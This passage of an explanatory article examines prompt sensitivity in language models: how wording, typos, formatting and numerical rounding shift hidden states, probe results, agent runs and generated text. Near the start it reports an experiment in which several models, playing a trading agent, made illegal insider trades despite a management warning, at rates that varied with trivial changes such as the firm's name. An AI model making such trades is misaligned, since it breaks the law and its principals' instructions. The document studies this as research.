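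Another experiment, on seven models from 2024 and 2025, found much larger effects. Each model played a trading agent for a struggling company and received a tip about a coming merger, along with a warning that management would disapprove of using it. The researchers wrote 36 variations of the scenario, ran each one 300 times, and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 did not make the illegal trade in any version. The other four models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families, behaved very differently across versions. Three of them had an illegal trade rate of 0% in one version and between 70% and 88% in another. Changes to wording and sentence structure had the largest effects overall, while changes to punctuation and layout had smaller but still significant effects.

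The rewording also changed some details. In one full rewrite, the merger became an acquisition, the tip sounded less certain and the company's loss on the stock rose from 7% to 8%. Trading on inside information is illegal in every version, so no reader has a good reason to refuse in one and trade in another, even if a real trader might find one tip more tempting.

The problem is clearest when only the fictional company's name changes. Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43% of runs when its employer was called Meridian Partners, 53% for Granite Capital, 77% for WhiteStone Inc and 88% for Phoenix Asset Management. The name has no bearing on whether the trade is legal, yet changing it more than doubled the rate of illegal trades. With 300 runs per name, chance would typically move each figure by no more than about 3 points. The runs all use the same scenario, so they don't show how often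 a name would matter in other situations.

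## Whether two versions reach the same internal state

The name of a fictional company could affect Llama-3.3-70B's trades only by changing the model's hidden states. The injectivity theorem implies that two versions of a prompt almost never share a hidden state, but studies seem to disagree about whether their states become more alike inside the model. One study found that the states of different versions of a prompt move further apart as they pass through the layers, while another found that the states of different versions of the same program become more alike.

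### A limit on how much the answer can change

Liu and Chu, in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat a model as a function $f$ that turns a hidden state $h$ into the log probability of one next token, such as the letter of the correct option. Suppose two versions of a prompt have the states $h_0$ and $h_1$ at some layer, with the difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$. If the difference is small, a straight-line approximation (the first-order Taylor expansion) gives

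$$f(h_1) - f(h_0) \approx g \cdot \Delta h$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, a vector that shows how steeply $f$ rises with each entry of $h_0$. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, such a sum is never larger than the product of the vectors' lengths, so

$$|f(h_1) - f(h_0)| \lesssim \|g\| \, \|\Delta h\|$$

The log probability changes by the full limit only if the state moves straight along the gradient. Suppose a state has two entries and the gradient is (0.1, 0). A shift of (70, 0) changes the log probability by 7, which multiplies the probability by about 1,100. A shift of (0, 70) is just as long, so it has the same limit of 7, but it leaves the log probability unchanged.

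Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between versions of the same ARC-Challenge question grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 70 in the last. The gradient became shorter, but not enough to compensate, so the limit rose. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is hard to avoid because language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas a good image classifier pulls images of the same kind together.

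The inequality doesn't fully support that conclusion. A high limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't cause one. The approximation also works only for small differences, and a distance of 70 may be far too large for it. Each pair of prompts also has only one final difference in log probability, whichever layer we use to calculate its limit. A low and valid limit at any single layer would mean that this difference is small, even if the limits at later layers were higher.

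Liu and Chu also tested the hidden state's effect directly by running one version of a prompt, replacing its state at a chosen layer with the state from another version, and letting the remaining layers finish the calculation. Without the replacement, the log probability of the correct answer in Qwen1.5-4B differed by an average of 2.49 between versions, a twelvefold difference in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 when they replaced it halfway through, and to 0.73, or about a twofold difference in probability, when they replaced it three quarters of the way through. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models.

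Replacing the states of all the tokens would have removed the difference completely, because the later layers would then have received identical inputs. The researchers probably replaced only one token's state, since two templates usually differ in length and their tokens don't line up. Later layers could then still use information from the other tokens in the original prompt.

This experiment shows that the hidden state carries the effect of the wording, but it doesn't show that distance is what matters. Copying a state from a question about Japan into a question about France would probably also make the two outputs more alike. A better test of distance would shift the state by the same amount in different directions and compare the effects.

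In most cases, typos in one to three words moved the internal states further than the same number of small formatting changes, and paraphrases moved them least. This is consistent with Brittlebench, where word-level edits did more damage than paraphrases. The results for template changes are unclear because the main text reports that reordering words moved the states further than replacing them with synonyms, while the appendix reports the opposite.

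Liu and Chu also found that models with higher limits tended to give less consistent answers than others in the same family. This is weak evidence, because each family had only two or three models. In all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variation in the correct option's raw score than the question did. This needn't affect accuracy, because a template that raises the scores of A, B, C and D by the same amount doesn't change which one the model chooses.

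### When versions of the same program become more alike

Code provides a stricter standard of sameness than most text, because a compiler ignores many of the spaces in a program. In *TOKDRIFT*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) rewrote Java and Python programs by adding such spaces or changing the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". They then asked nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families to fix the programs, translate them into the other language, or describe them well enough for the model to write them again. They ran the resulting code to check whether it worked.

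Small edits sometimes changed whether a model's output was correct. In one program, adding a space after the dot in ".factorial" changed the tokens from ".factor" and "ial" to "." and " factorial", and the model's translation went from wrong to right. Among the programs that an edit altered, the result flipped between right and wrong for an average of 9.3% after naming changes and 8.3% after spacing changes. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the flips. Many flips cancelled out, and no edit changed the models' average accuracy by more than 2.9 points.

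Flips were more common when the edit changed how the tokenizer split a name. For the largest DeepSeek model, naming changes flipped the result for 10.8% of programs where the split changed and 6.6% of the others. The programs in the first group may also have been longer or harder, so tokenization may not explain the whole gap.

Li and colleagues then compared hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the original and edited code was almost 0 at the input, rose towards the middle layers, where it mostly levelled off, and fell again at the output. The middle layers therefore seem to represent most of the edited code much like the original. The fall at the end makes sense because the last layers prepare the next token, and unusual spacing, like misspelling, tends to continue.

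Two edits kept the similarity low even in the middle layers: a space inside empty brackets, and a space between a closing bracket and a dot. Li and colleagues suggest that the model treats these versions as different in meaning and that these are the edits with the most flips. The second claim holds for the empty brackets, but the space before the dot isn't among the three spacing edits they single out as the most harmful. On GitHub, a major source of training code, both edited forms occur between about 700 and 1,700 times less often than the usual ones, which makes them the rarest of the edits that Li and colleagues could count. The model may simply have seen too few examples of them in training.

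### Distance, direction and the choice of token

Rising cosine similarity and growing distance are compatible, because cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are. If two vectors both have length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them is

$$\|h_1 - h_0\| = r\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

Hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer, since each layer adds to them. In this invented example, the two states point in more similar directions in the later layer but lie 45 times further apart:

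| Layer | Length of each state | Cosine similarity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Late | 100 | 0.9 | 45 |

In real models, the length of the internal states can greatly affect the distance between them. Qin and colleagues report both measures in the final layer after changes to capital letters, colons and option markers. The cosine similarity between versions averaged 0.965 and the distance 139 for the base model Mixtral-8x7B, compared with 0.942 and 17 for Llama-2-13B. Mixtral's states pointed in slightly more similar directions but were about eight times as far apart, and the formula implies that they were roughly ten times as long.

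The two measures can disagree about the same pair of models. The instruction-tuned version of Mixtral had a lower cosine similarity (0.875) and a smaller distance (136) than the base version, so its hidden states were more sensitive to the template by cosine similarity but slightly less sensitive by distance. The measures disagreed in this way for two of the 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Neither measure showed a consistent effect of instruction tuning. The tuned model was more stable in seven pairs by cosine similarity and in nine by distance.

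An appendix to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* contains more evidence that vector length affects the distance between versions. In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance suddenly drops in certain layers, and the gradient jumps in the same layers. A change in vector length would produce both effects, because halving every vector halves the distance and doubles the gradient, leaving their product the same.

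For the same reason, longer vectors can't explain why the product of the two also rises across the layers in all 11 models. The choice of token can probably explain this rise. Li and colleagues compared the states of the last token in each edited stretch of code. The two versions usually have different tokens there, with nearly unrelated starting vectors, so the similarity can't fall much but can rise as the layers take in the context and reassemble broken words.

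Liu and Chu's formula uses one state per prompt, most likely that of the last token, from which the model predicts the answer. Some of their templates end with the same token, such as the colon in "Answer:", so the last token's state starts out identical in those versions. It can diverge only as attention brings in information from the parts of the prompt that differ. A typo's effect may therefore fade where the typo occurs while growing at the end of the prompt.

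Neither study settles this, because Liu and Chu's appendices contain no cosine similarities for language models and Li and colleagues' appendices contain no distances. Settling it would require tracking both measures for both tokens through the layers of one model. The contrast with image classifiers also needs a new test, since Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to the same length before measuring distances, but not the language models' vectors. Even in the classifier, images of the same kind moved apart again in the final stage.

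### Whether a garbled statement still registers as true

Similarity alone doesn't show whether a hidden state still contains the information the model needs. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using probes designed to distinguish true statements from false ones. They tested ten OLMo, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The texts included simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, as well as questions from three benchmarks, each paired with a right or wrong answer.

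They measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Haller and colleagues made one to five random typos in each statement, inserted stray punctuation, or changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. They also translated the statements into French and Spanish. For Llama-3.1-8B, both a simple and a more complex probe reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. So did asking the model whether a statement is correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. The AUC of all three methods fell as the edits became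 heavier.

For typos, punctuation and word order, the drop in AUC was roughly proportional to the rise in perplexity. Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how little a text resembles the training data. For OLMo, whose training data is public, they confirmed that texts with higher perplexity tend to contain rarer sequences of tokens. But translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation.

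They conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that depends on the exact form of a statement. But a typo in the prompt can't change what a model has stored in its parameters, so it can only stop the model from using that knowledge or stop the probe from detecting its use.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the problem isn't just the probe. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each edited set of statements, so the probes didn't fail merely because they had only seen clean text. The model's answers about whether statements were correct also got worse, and for Llama-3.1-8B they declined faster than the probes did.

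The results for the largest model, however, suggest that the probes missed something. On the simple statements, the more complex probe's AUC declined more than three times as steeply for Llama-3.1-70B as for the 8-billion-parameter version, but the larger model's own judgements declined less steeply than the smaller one's. If the larger model's knowledge were more fragile, its judgements should have declined more steeply too. The larger model's hidden states have twice as many entries, which may make it harder for a probe to find the relevant pattern in the same number of noisy statements.

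The probes also read only the last token, in a layer that Haller and colleagues chose for its performance on clean text. The model might need more layers to interpret a damaged statement, or might store the relevant information at another token. Five random changes can destroy the meaning of a short statement, since even one wrong letter can turn "a cat" into "a rat". Nobody checked how many of the edited statements people could still judge.

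Among MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, the probes' AUC started higher but fell at least as fast. Haller and colleagues take this as evidence that a good benchmark score doesn't imply robust knowledge. But the model had answered only the original questions. A stronger test would select edited questions that the model still answers correctly. If the probe failed on those, the probe would be at fault, because the model would evidently still have the information.

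A flat result doesn't prove that a model is robust, either. Gemma-3-4B seemed to lose almost nothing on the simple statements, but the simple probe's AUC for this model hardly changed on any of the four datasets, most likely because the probe had never learned to separate true from false and its AUC started near 0.5, with little room to fall. The comparison between topics has a similar weakness. Haller and colleagues present electrical engineering as fairly robust despite its unfamiliar wording, but its AUC started at only 0.64. The history topics, which declined steeply from about 0.8, also had questions roughly ten times as long.

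The results show that heavy errors interfere with judging whether a statement is true, at least in models of this generation. They don't show whether the knowledge itself is fragile or only its readout. Finding information in a model's hidden states also doesn't establish that the model uses it, since the number probes described earlier found information that the models failed to use in their answers.

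### Which combinations of words produce the answer

A hidden state has thousands of entries, few of which mean anything to a person. Qin and colleagues instead break the model's output into contributions from combinations of input words, which they call interactions. They hide some of the words by replacing them with a special token, record the model's score for the correct answer, and repeat this for every possible selection of words. The score is $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. The interaction of a set of words $S$ is then

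$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the score when only the words in $T$ are visible. In other words, $I_S$ is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in $S$ are present.

This example uses the question "Which of these animals does not lay eggs?", whose correct answer is "dogs", with only the words "not", "lay" and "eggs" hidden. The table gives invented scores for two versions of the prompt, one ending in "Answer:" and the other in "ANSWER:".

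| Visible words | Score, "Answer:" | Interaction | Score, "ANSWER:" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | | 0 | |
| not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eggs | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| not, lay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, eggs | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| lay, eggs | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| not, lay, eggs | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With the first layout, "not" and "eggs" together score 1. On their own they contribute 0 and −1, so their interaction is 2. The interactions in each column add up to 3, the score for the complete question. The model therefore gives exactly the same answer with both layouts, but the interaction of "not" and "eggs" has changed from 2 to −1, and that of all three words has doubled. (The full method also includes interactions that any one of several words can trigger.)

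To measure sensitivity, Qin and colleagues keep only the interactions with sizeable effects, which they call salient, and average their relative change:

$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

Here $I$ and $I'$ are the values for the two layouts. The result is 0 for no change, 0.67 if an interaction doubles, and 2, the maximum, whenever its sign flips. In the example, the four interactions that aren't zero score 0, 2, 0 and 0.67, so their average is 0.67. (The real calculation first puts the interactions on a common scale.)

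Qin and colleagues applied this measure to 50 open-weight models, using five layouts that differed only in details such as capital letters and colons. The averages ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral-7B. Even the lowest average is what the measure would give if every salient interaction had grown or shrunk by a factor of about 4.5.

Even when the model gave the same answer to both layouts, most salient interactions changed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two. These unstable interactions made up 60 to 80% of the salient interactions in the individual questions that Qin and colleagues examined closely. When the answer did change, about half of the interactions changed sign and fewer than 7% stayed stable. On the question about eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made one model switch its answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction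 of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Much of this instability concerns texts that nobody would send. A question with nine words that can be hidden has 512 versions, and only one of them is the complete question. In the invented example, the two layouts differ only in how the model responds when "lay" is missing. Models with less stable interactions also gave less consistent answers, so the measure has some connection with ordinary behaviour. But an unstable interaction doesn't by itself show that the model reached its answer by unreliable reasoning.

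### What makes the interactions more stable

Qin and colleagues found four factors that reduce the sensitivity of interactions. Nearly all instruction-tuned models were more stable than their base versions. Larger models were generally more stable than smaller ones. Qwen2.5's average sensitivity, for example, fell from 1.68 at half a billion parameters to 1.27 at 72 billion. Adding solved examples to the prompt also helped, and for most models the first example helped most. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were more stable than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Qin and colleagues suggest that a small change in layout can cause a mixture-of-experts model to send the same word to different parts.

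All four factors worked mainly by stabilising interactions among small groups of words, containing at most a third of the words in the question and its options. Interactions among larger groups were initially the least stable and hardly improved. Qin and colleagues found this surprising and infer that models learn stable simple combinations more easily than stable complex ones.

Random noise could explain at least part of the pattern more simply. An interaction between two words combines four scores, while one between nine words combines 512. If every score varies a little at random between layouts, the nine-word interaction typically varies about 11 times as much as the two-word interaction. Once this noise is much larger than the interaction itself, reducing it by a third makes little difference, because the relative change between two mostly random numbers stays about the same. A model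 could therefore become steadier by the same amount on all its inputs and still show most of the improvement in interactions between few words.

### The same task from instructions and from examples

So far, the versions of a prompt have shared most of their words. People can also give a model the same task in completely different ways, with an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" or with a few solved examples, such as Japan and Tokyo. Both prompts lead to the answer Cairo when the last country is Egypt. They differ much more than two surface forms of one prompt do, so comparing them is a harder test of whether the model represents the task in the same way.

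Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the two forms on 50 simple tasks, using a method called function vectors. For examples, it works as follows:

1. Give the model correct examples of a task and record the average output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show the task. Put the recorded output of one head back and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
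3. Choose the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks and add up their recorded outputs to get the task's function vector.
4. Add this vector to the hidden state in a prompt that doesn't explain the task, and see whether the model performs it anyway.

Davidson and colleagues adapted the method to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with irrelevant text. Without instructions or examples, the models answered fewer than 20% of the questions correctly. Adding the resulting instruction vector raised this to more than 50% in the best models.

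However, the models relied mostly on different heads for the two forms. Of the top 20 heads for each form, only seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. This is still more overlap than expected by chance, because these models have hundreds of heads and two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Among the shared heads, those in later layers produced more similar outputs for the two forms.

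Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, as expected if they carried different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit comes from steering the model more strongly towards the task.

Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads chosen for one form with the outputs recorded for the other. The heads chosen for instructions usually worked fairly well with outputs from examples, while the reverse combination did worse. The researchers suggest that learning from examples is the more basic ability, since base models already have it, whereas following instructions depends more on further training. In OLMo-2-7B, instruction vectors became more effective after training on sample replies, and again after training on people's preferences between replies.

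The method may exaggerate the difference between the two forms. Shuffled examples still show that the questions are countries and the answers are cities, whereas irrelevant text shows neither. Restoring a head's output must therefore supply more information when the text is irrelevant, which could favour different heads. Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge they can't rule out a common representation that function vectors don't capture. They tested only short tasks, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

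Even so, the results matter for using hidden states to monitor which task a model is carrying out. A detector built from prompts that give examples of a task may miss the same task when a user describes it in words.

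## How a small difference grows over a long answer

Two versions of a prompt can put a model in different hidden states before it generates its first token, and a long answer takes hundreds or thousands of further steps. Each chosen token becomes part of the model's input, so one different token changes the input to every later step.

### How one token flips

Suppose the program always picks the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. A small change in the probabilities then has no visible effect unless it puts a different token on top. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the exact condition. Let $z_a$ be the score of the leading token and $z_b$ the score of a rival, and suppose a disturbance changes them by $\Delta z_a$ and $\Delta z_b$. The rival overtakes the leader when

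$$\Delta z_b - \Delta z_a > z_a - z_b$$

If the disturbance lowers the highest score by 0.01 and raises the second-highest by 0.015, the gap between them shrinks by 0.025. That changes the model's choice if the gap was 0.02, but not if it was 0.1.

Even if flips are rare, two runs are likely to differ at some point in a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.2% chance of flipping, two runs stay identical for $n$ tokens with probability $0.998^n$, which is 82% for 100 tokens, 37% for 500 and about 2% for 2,000. Half of all pairs would differ within about 350 tokens.

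Real flips are more clustered than this. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 predictions by Qwen2.5-0.5B with and without a tiny numerical disturbance and found 62 flips, a rate of 0.19%. All 62 came from the 4.3% of predictions in which the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Two answers with few of these near-ties may therefore never diverge. If half of all answers had no near-ties and the other half had a 0.4% risk per token, the average risk would still be 0.2%, but about 50% of pairs would stay identical for 2,000 tokens, compared with 2% if every answer had the same risk.

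### Why identical prompts give different answers

The prompts in that test were identical, and the disturbance came from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because the computer rounds away each 0.004. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Servers usually process several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size partly determines the order in which the software adds numbers. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other prompts the server is handling.

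Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect by running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length, on the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500. They used greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. The text differed between set-ups for more than 90% of the problems in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and for 2.2% in FP32, a more precise 32-bit format. These figures count a problem if any of the 12 texts differs, so any two particular runs would differ less often.

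In one test, the model's most likely next word changed between runs. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a score difference of 0.125, which is the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. The two scores were probably one rounding step apart in one run and equal in the other.

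Du and colleagues found many exact ties of this kind when they ran TinyLlama-1.1B in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format. The two formats produced different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. In 30 of those 59 cases, the top two scores in BF16 were exactly tied where the texts first differed. When the texts agreed, the typical gap between the top two scores was 5.9. The rounding error in the hidden states was about the same in both groups, so its size didn't determine which texts differed.

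Calculating with more precise numbers reduces flips. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty repeated their 32,640 predictions in three formats on one chip, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. But full 32-bit calculation takes about twice the memory and time, so most services are unlikely to use it.

A quick check can also miss the noise. In another of their tests, texts of 512 tokens gave identical results at all three batch sizes. With texts of 384 tokens, over half the predictions shifted slightly in batches of 8 and 16, and none did in batches of 32. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similarly irregular result for one prompt to Qwen3-8B. The answer changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but matched the original in batches of 32 and 128.

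### Judging a typo against the noise

A model's answers can change even when the prompt doesn't. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed only the batch size, 53.8% of a small model's answers to GSM8K problems changed somewhere. So if 60% of answers change their wording after a typo, that rate alone doesn't show that the typo had a large effect. A fair test has to run the original prompt again, under conditions that vary as much as those for the edited prompt, and compare the two rates. JudgeSense used this design for judges. Brittlebench used single runs, so its results can't separate a typo's effect from noise.

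A typo differs from a rounding error in size. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ranges of disturbance. The smallest vanish inside the model, somewhat larger ones have effects comparable to those of rounding errors, and real changes to the input outweigh the rounding. A typo replaces whole tokens, so it probably belongs to the last range and should make the generated texts diverge sooner than rounding alone would. It can also change the prompt's length, and therefore the order in which the model adds numbers, so an edited prompt often introduces new rounding errors.

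### Whether generation is chaotic

Sensitive dependence means that tiny differences at the start of a process grow into large ones. The usual measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby paths separate. If the distance between them is $d(0)$ at the start and $d(T)$ after $T$ steps, the finite-time exponent is

$$\lambda_T = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{d(T)}{d(0)}$$

A positive exponent means that the paths move apart, and a negative one means that they come together. If the distance grows from 0.001 to 0.1 in 20 steps, the exponent is 0.23, and the distance doubles about every three steps. In a chaotic system, even the smallest initial difference grows this way, while the paths stay within a limited region.

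Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, looked for this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding. They added tiny random numbers to the prompt's token vectors, because editing the text would not have let them control the size of the change. In about 90% of pairs, the two generated texts matched at first. During this time the difference existed only in the hidden states, and it could even shrink, which made the exponent negative. Then one token changed, and the distance jumped and quickly reached its maximum.

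This jump makes the exponent a poor description of the change. Suppose the distance stays at 0.001 for 300 tokens and jumps to 0.5 at token 301. The exponent is 0 at token 300, 0.021 at token 301 and 0.006 at token 1,000, although the distance hasn't changed since the jump. If the distance had been 0.0001 before jumping to 0.5, the exponent at token 301 would be 0.028, even though the texts would be the same. In a smooth chaotic system, starting with a smaller difference gives a better estimate of the same rate. With discrete tokens, a small enough difference changes no token before the answer ends, unless two candidate tokens are exactly tied.

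Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate and that exponential curves usually fit their data badly. They propose counting the tokens before the first flip instead, which is also easier to interpret.

They also tested how the disturbance survives for so long by limiting how many recent tokens the model's attention could reach. With medium limits, the texts never separated, because identical new tokens eventually pushed the disturbed prompt out of reach. With limits large enough to keep the prompt within reach, the texts separated, but only after a delay. A typo also stays in the prompt, so it can affect a near-tie between possible next tokens hundreds of tokens into an answer that has so far matched the original word for word.

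The exponent is easier to compute if the model never has to choose a token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back the average of all token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so the input could change smoothly. Models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters either settled into repeating text or became chaotic with positive exponents, depending on the temperature and on a vector that Jones added to the hidden states. In the smallest model, changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. The same model can therefore amplify rounding errors under some settings and suppress them under others. The exponents don't apply to ordinary answers, however, because these loops kept a fixed prompt and one changing vector, while an ordinary answer grows with every token.

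In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a review of about 200 papers, Farid (2026) lists the separation of nearby generations as measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. But Farid also writes that the exponent for generation, which describes how fast the texts separate, "has not been measured". Both statements are reasonable, because researchers have seen texts separate but have no reliable figure for the rate.

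Texts that have separated do not keep moving further apart. *Stochastic Dynamics of Long-Horizon Generative Model* (2026) had nine models write 1,000 tokens after each of 1,000 prompts. In its examples from Qwen2.5-3B, the distances between hidden states fell during generation and then fluctuated around a level above zero. The models could not end their replies early, which may have pushed them towards similar, repetitive text.

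An earlier paper, *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025), went further and described language models as chaotic systems. It introduced a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" to measure growth from layer to layer. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length of the hidden states grew by about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and 8% per layer after that. But two hidden states can both get longer without moving apart, as when every layer adds the same vector to both. The model also has only 40 layers, so this growth can't continue over a long answer the way growth from token to token can.

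The study tested small disturbances by suppressing neurons inside the model and left the prompt unchanged. Sensitive dependence means that two slightly different starting points in the same system lead to very different outcomes, but suppressing neurons changes the system itself. A calculator with a broken circuit also gives wrong answers, but that doesn't make it chaotic. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the model is chaotic, and it provides no evidence about the effect of typos in a prompt.

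### Different words, same result

Two solutions to a problem can be worded very differently and still reach the same answer. In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16, TinyLlama wrote identical texts for 41% of GSM8K problems and gave the same final answer for 58%, so only about 29% of the pairs that differed reached the same answer. Outcomes agreed far more often when Qwen2.5-3B wrote programs. Its two programs were identical for just 26.2% of HumanEval problems, but for 97.6% they either both passed the tests or both failed. The model solves about half of this benchmark, so the agreement isn't simply due to the programs always failing.

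The same model's mathematics answers were less stable. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but 19 problems were correct in only one of the two formats. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% were correct in just one format. This may be because a model that can solve a problem reliably can reach the answer by several routes, while a model that is guessing may give a different number each time. Two models are too few to establish this.

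Rounding may therefore explain some of the flips between right and wrong answers in TOKDRIFT, since greedy decoding doesn't rule it out. Running both versions of each program in FP32 would show how many of the flips remain.

Runs of an agent have more opportunities to diverge because an agent works in many steps, running commands and reading the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on 500 software repair tasks, using three open-weight models from 2025 and two programs that connect a model to its tools. Across ten identical runs, an agent's highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Greedy decoding delayed the divergence but did not make the scores clearly steadier. For Qwen3-32B with one of the two programs, the median position of the first different token was 32 with greedy decoding and 9 with ordinary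 sampling.

In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the outcomes to the early difference in wording, which is plausible, but later differences between the runs could also have decided the result. A stronger test would start many runs from each of the two phrases and compare the success rates.

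Both runs used the same tool but gave it different instructions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes that this is typical: agents repeat their sequence of tools more reliably than the details they give each tool. The Django example fits this proposal, but it also shows the limits of using tool sequences to measure agreement, since the same sequence can lead to opposite results.

Repeated runs measure this more directly. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that, with ordinary sampling, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Its result would therefore vary between attempts for about 37% of tasks. For Devstral-2, which had the highest scores, the estimates are 76.2% and 49.1%, a difference of about 27% of tasks.

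When no test can check an answer, researchers need another way to compare meaning. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran a company's document-search system ten times per question and compared the answers with two automatic scores, one for shared wording and one for similar meaning. A high meaning score with a low wording score suggests that the system said the same thing in other words, although such scores can miss a single negation.

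Measuring a typo's effect on an agent would take many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of noise, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. If a typo lowered an agent's score by one point, researchers would therefore need about 18,000 task attempts with the typo and another 18,000 without it to reliably detect the drop.

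## Why the model's sameness differs from a person's

People read to learn what the writer means, so once they have worked out the intended word, they can forget the typo. A language model learned to read by predicting how texts continue, and the typo is still useful for that because it is evidence about who wrote the text.

### What a typo reveals about its author

Suppose 20% of authors are careless. Typos occur in 50% of their texts and in 5% of other people's. Careless authors get 30% of their answers wrong, and the others get 10% wrong. A reader who has seen nothing else should expect an error rate of 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. A typo changes the odds on the author:

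$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{typo}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.10}{0.14} \approx 0.71$$

If the text has a typo, the expected error rate rises to 0.71 × 30% + 0.29 × 10%, or about 24%, and if it has none, the rate falls to about 12%. The typo causes none of these errors, but a model that ignored it would have to predict 14% in both cases, which is less accurate. Training therefore rewards the model for treating the two versions differently.

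Someone who mistypes a word when asking the model a question still wants the right answer, which may differ from the answer that people who mistype words usually give.

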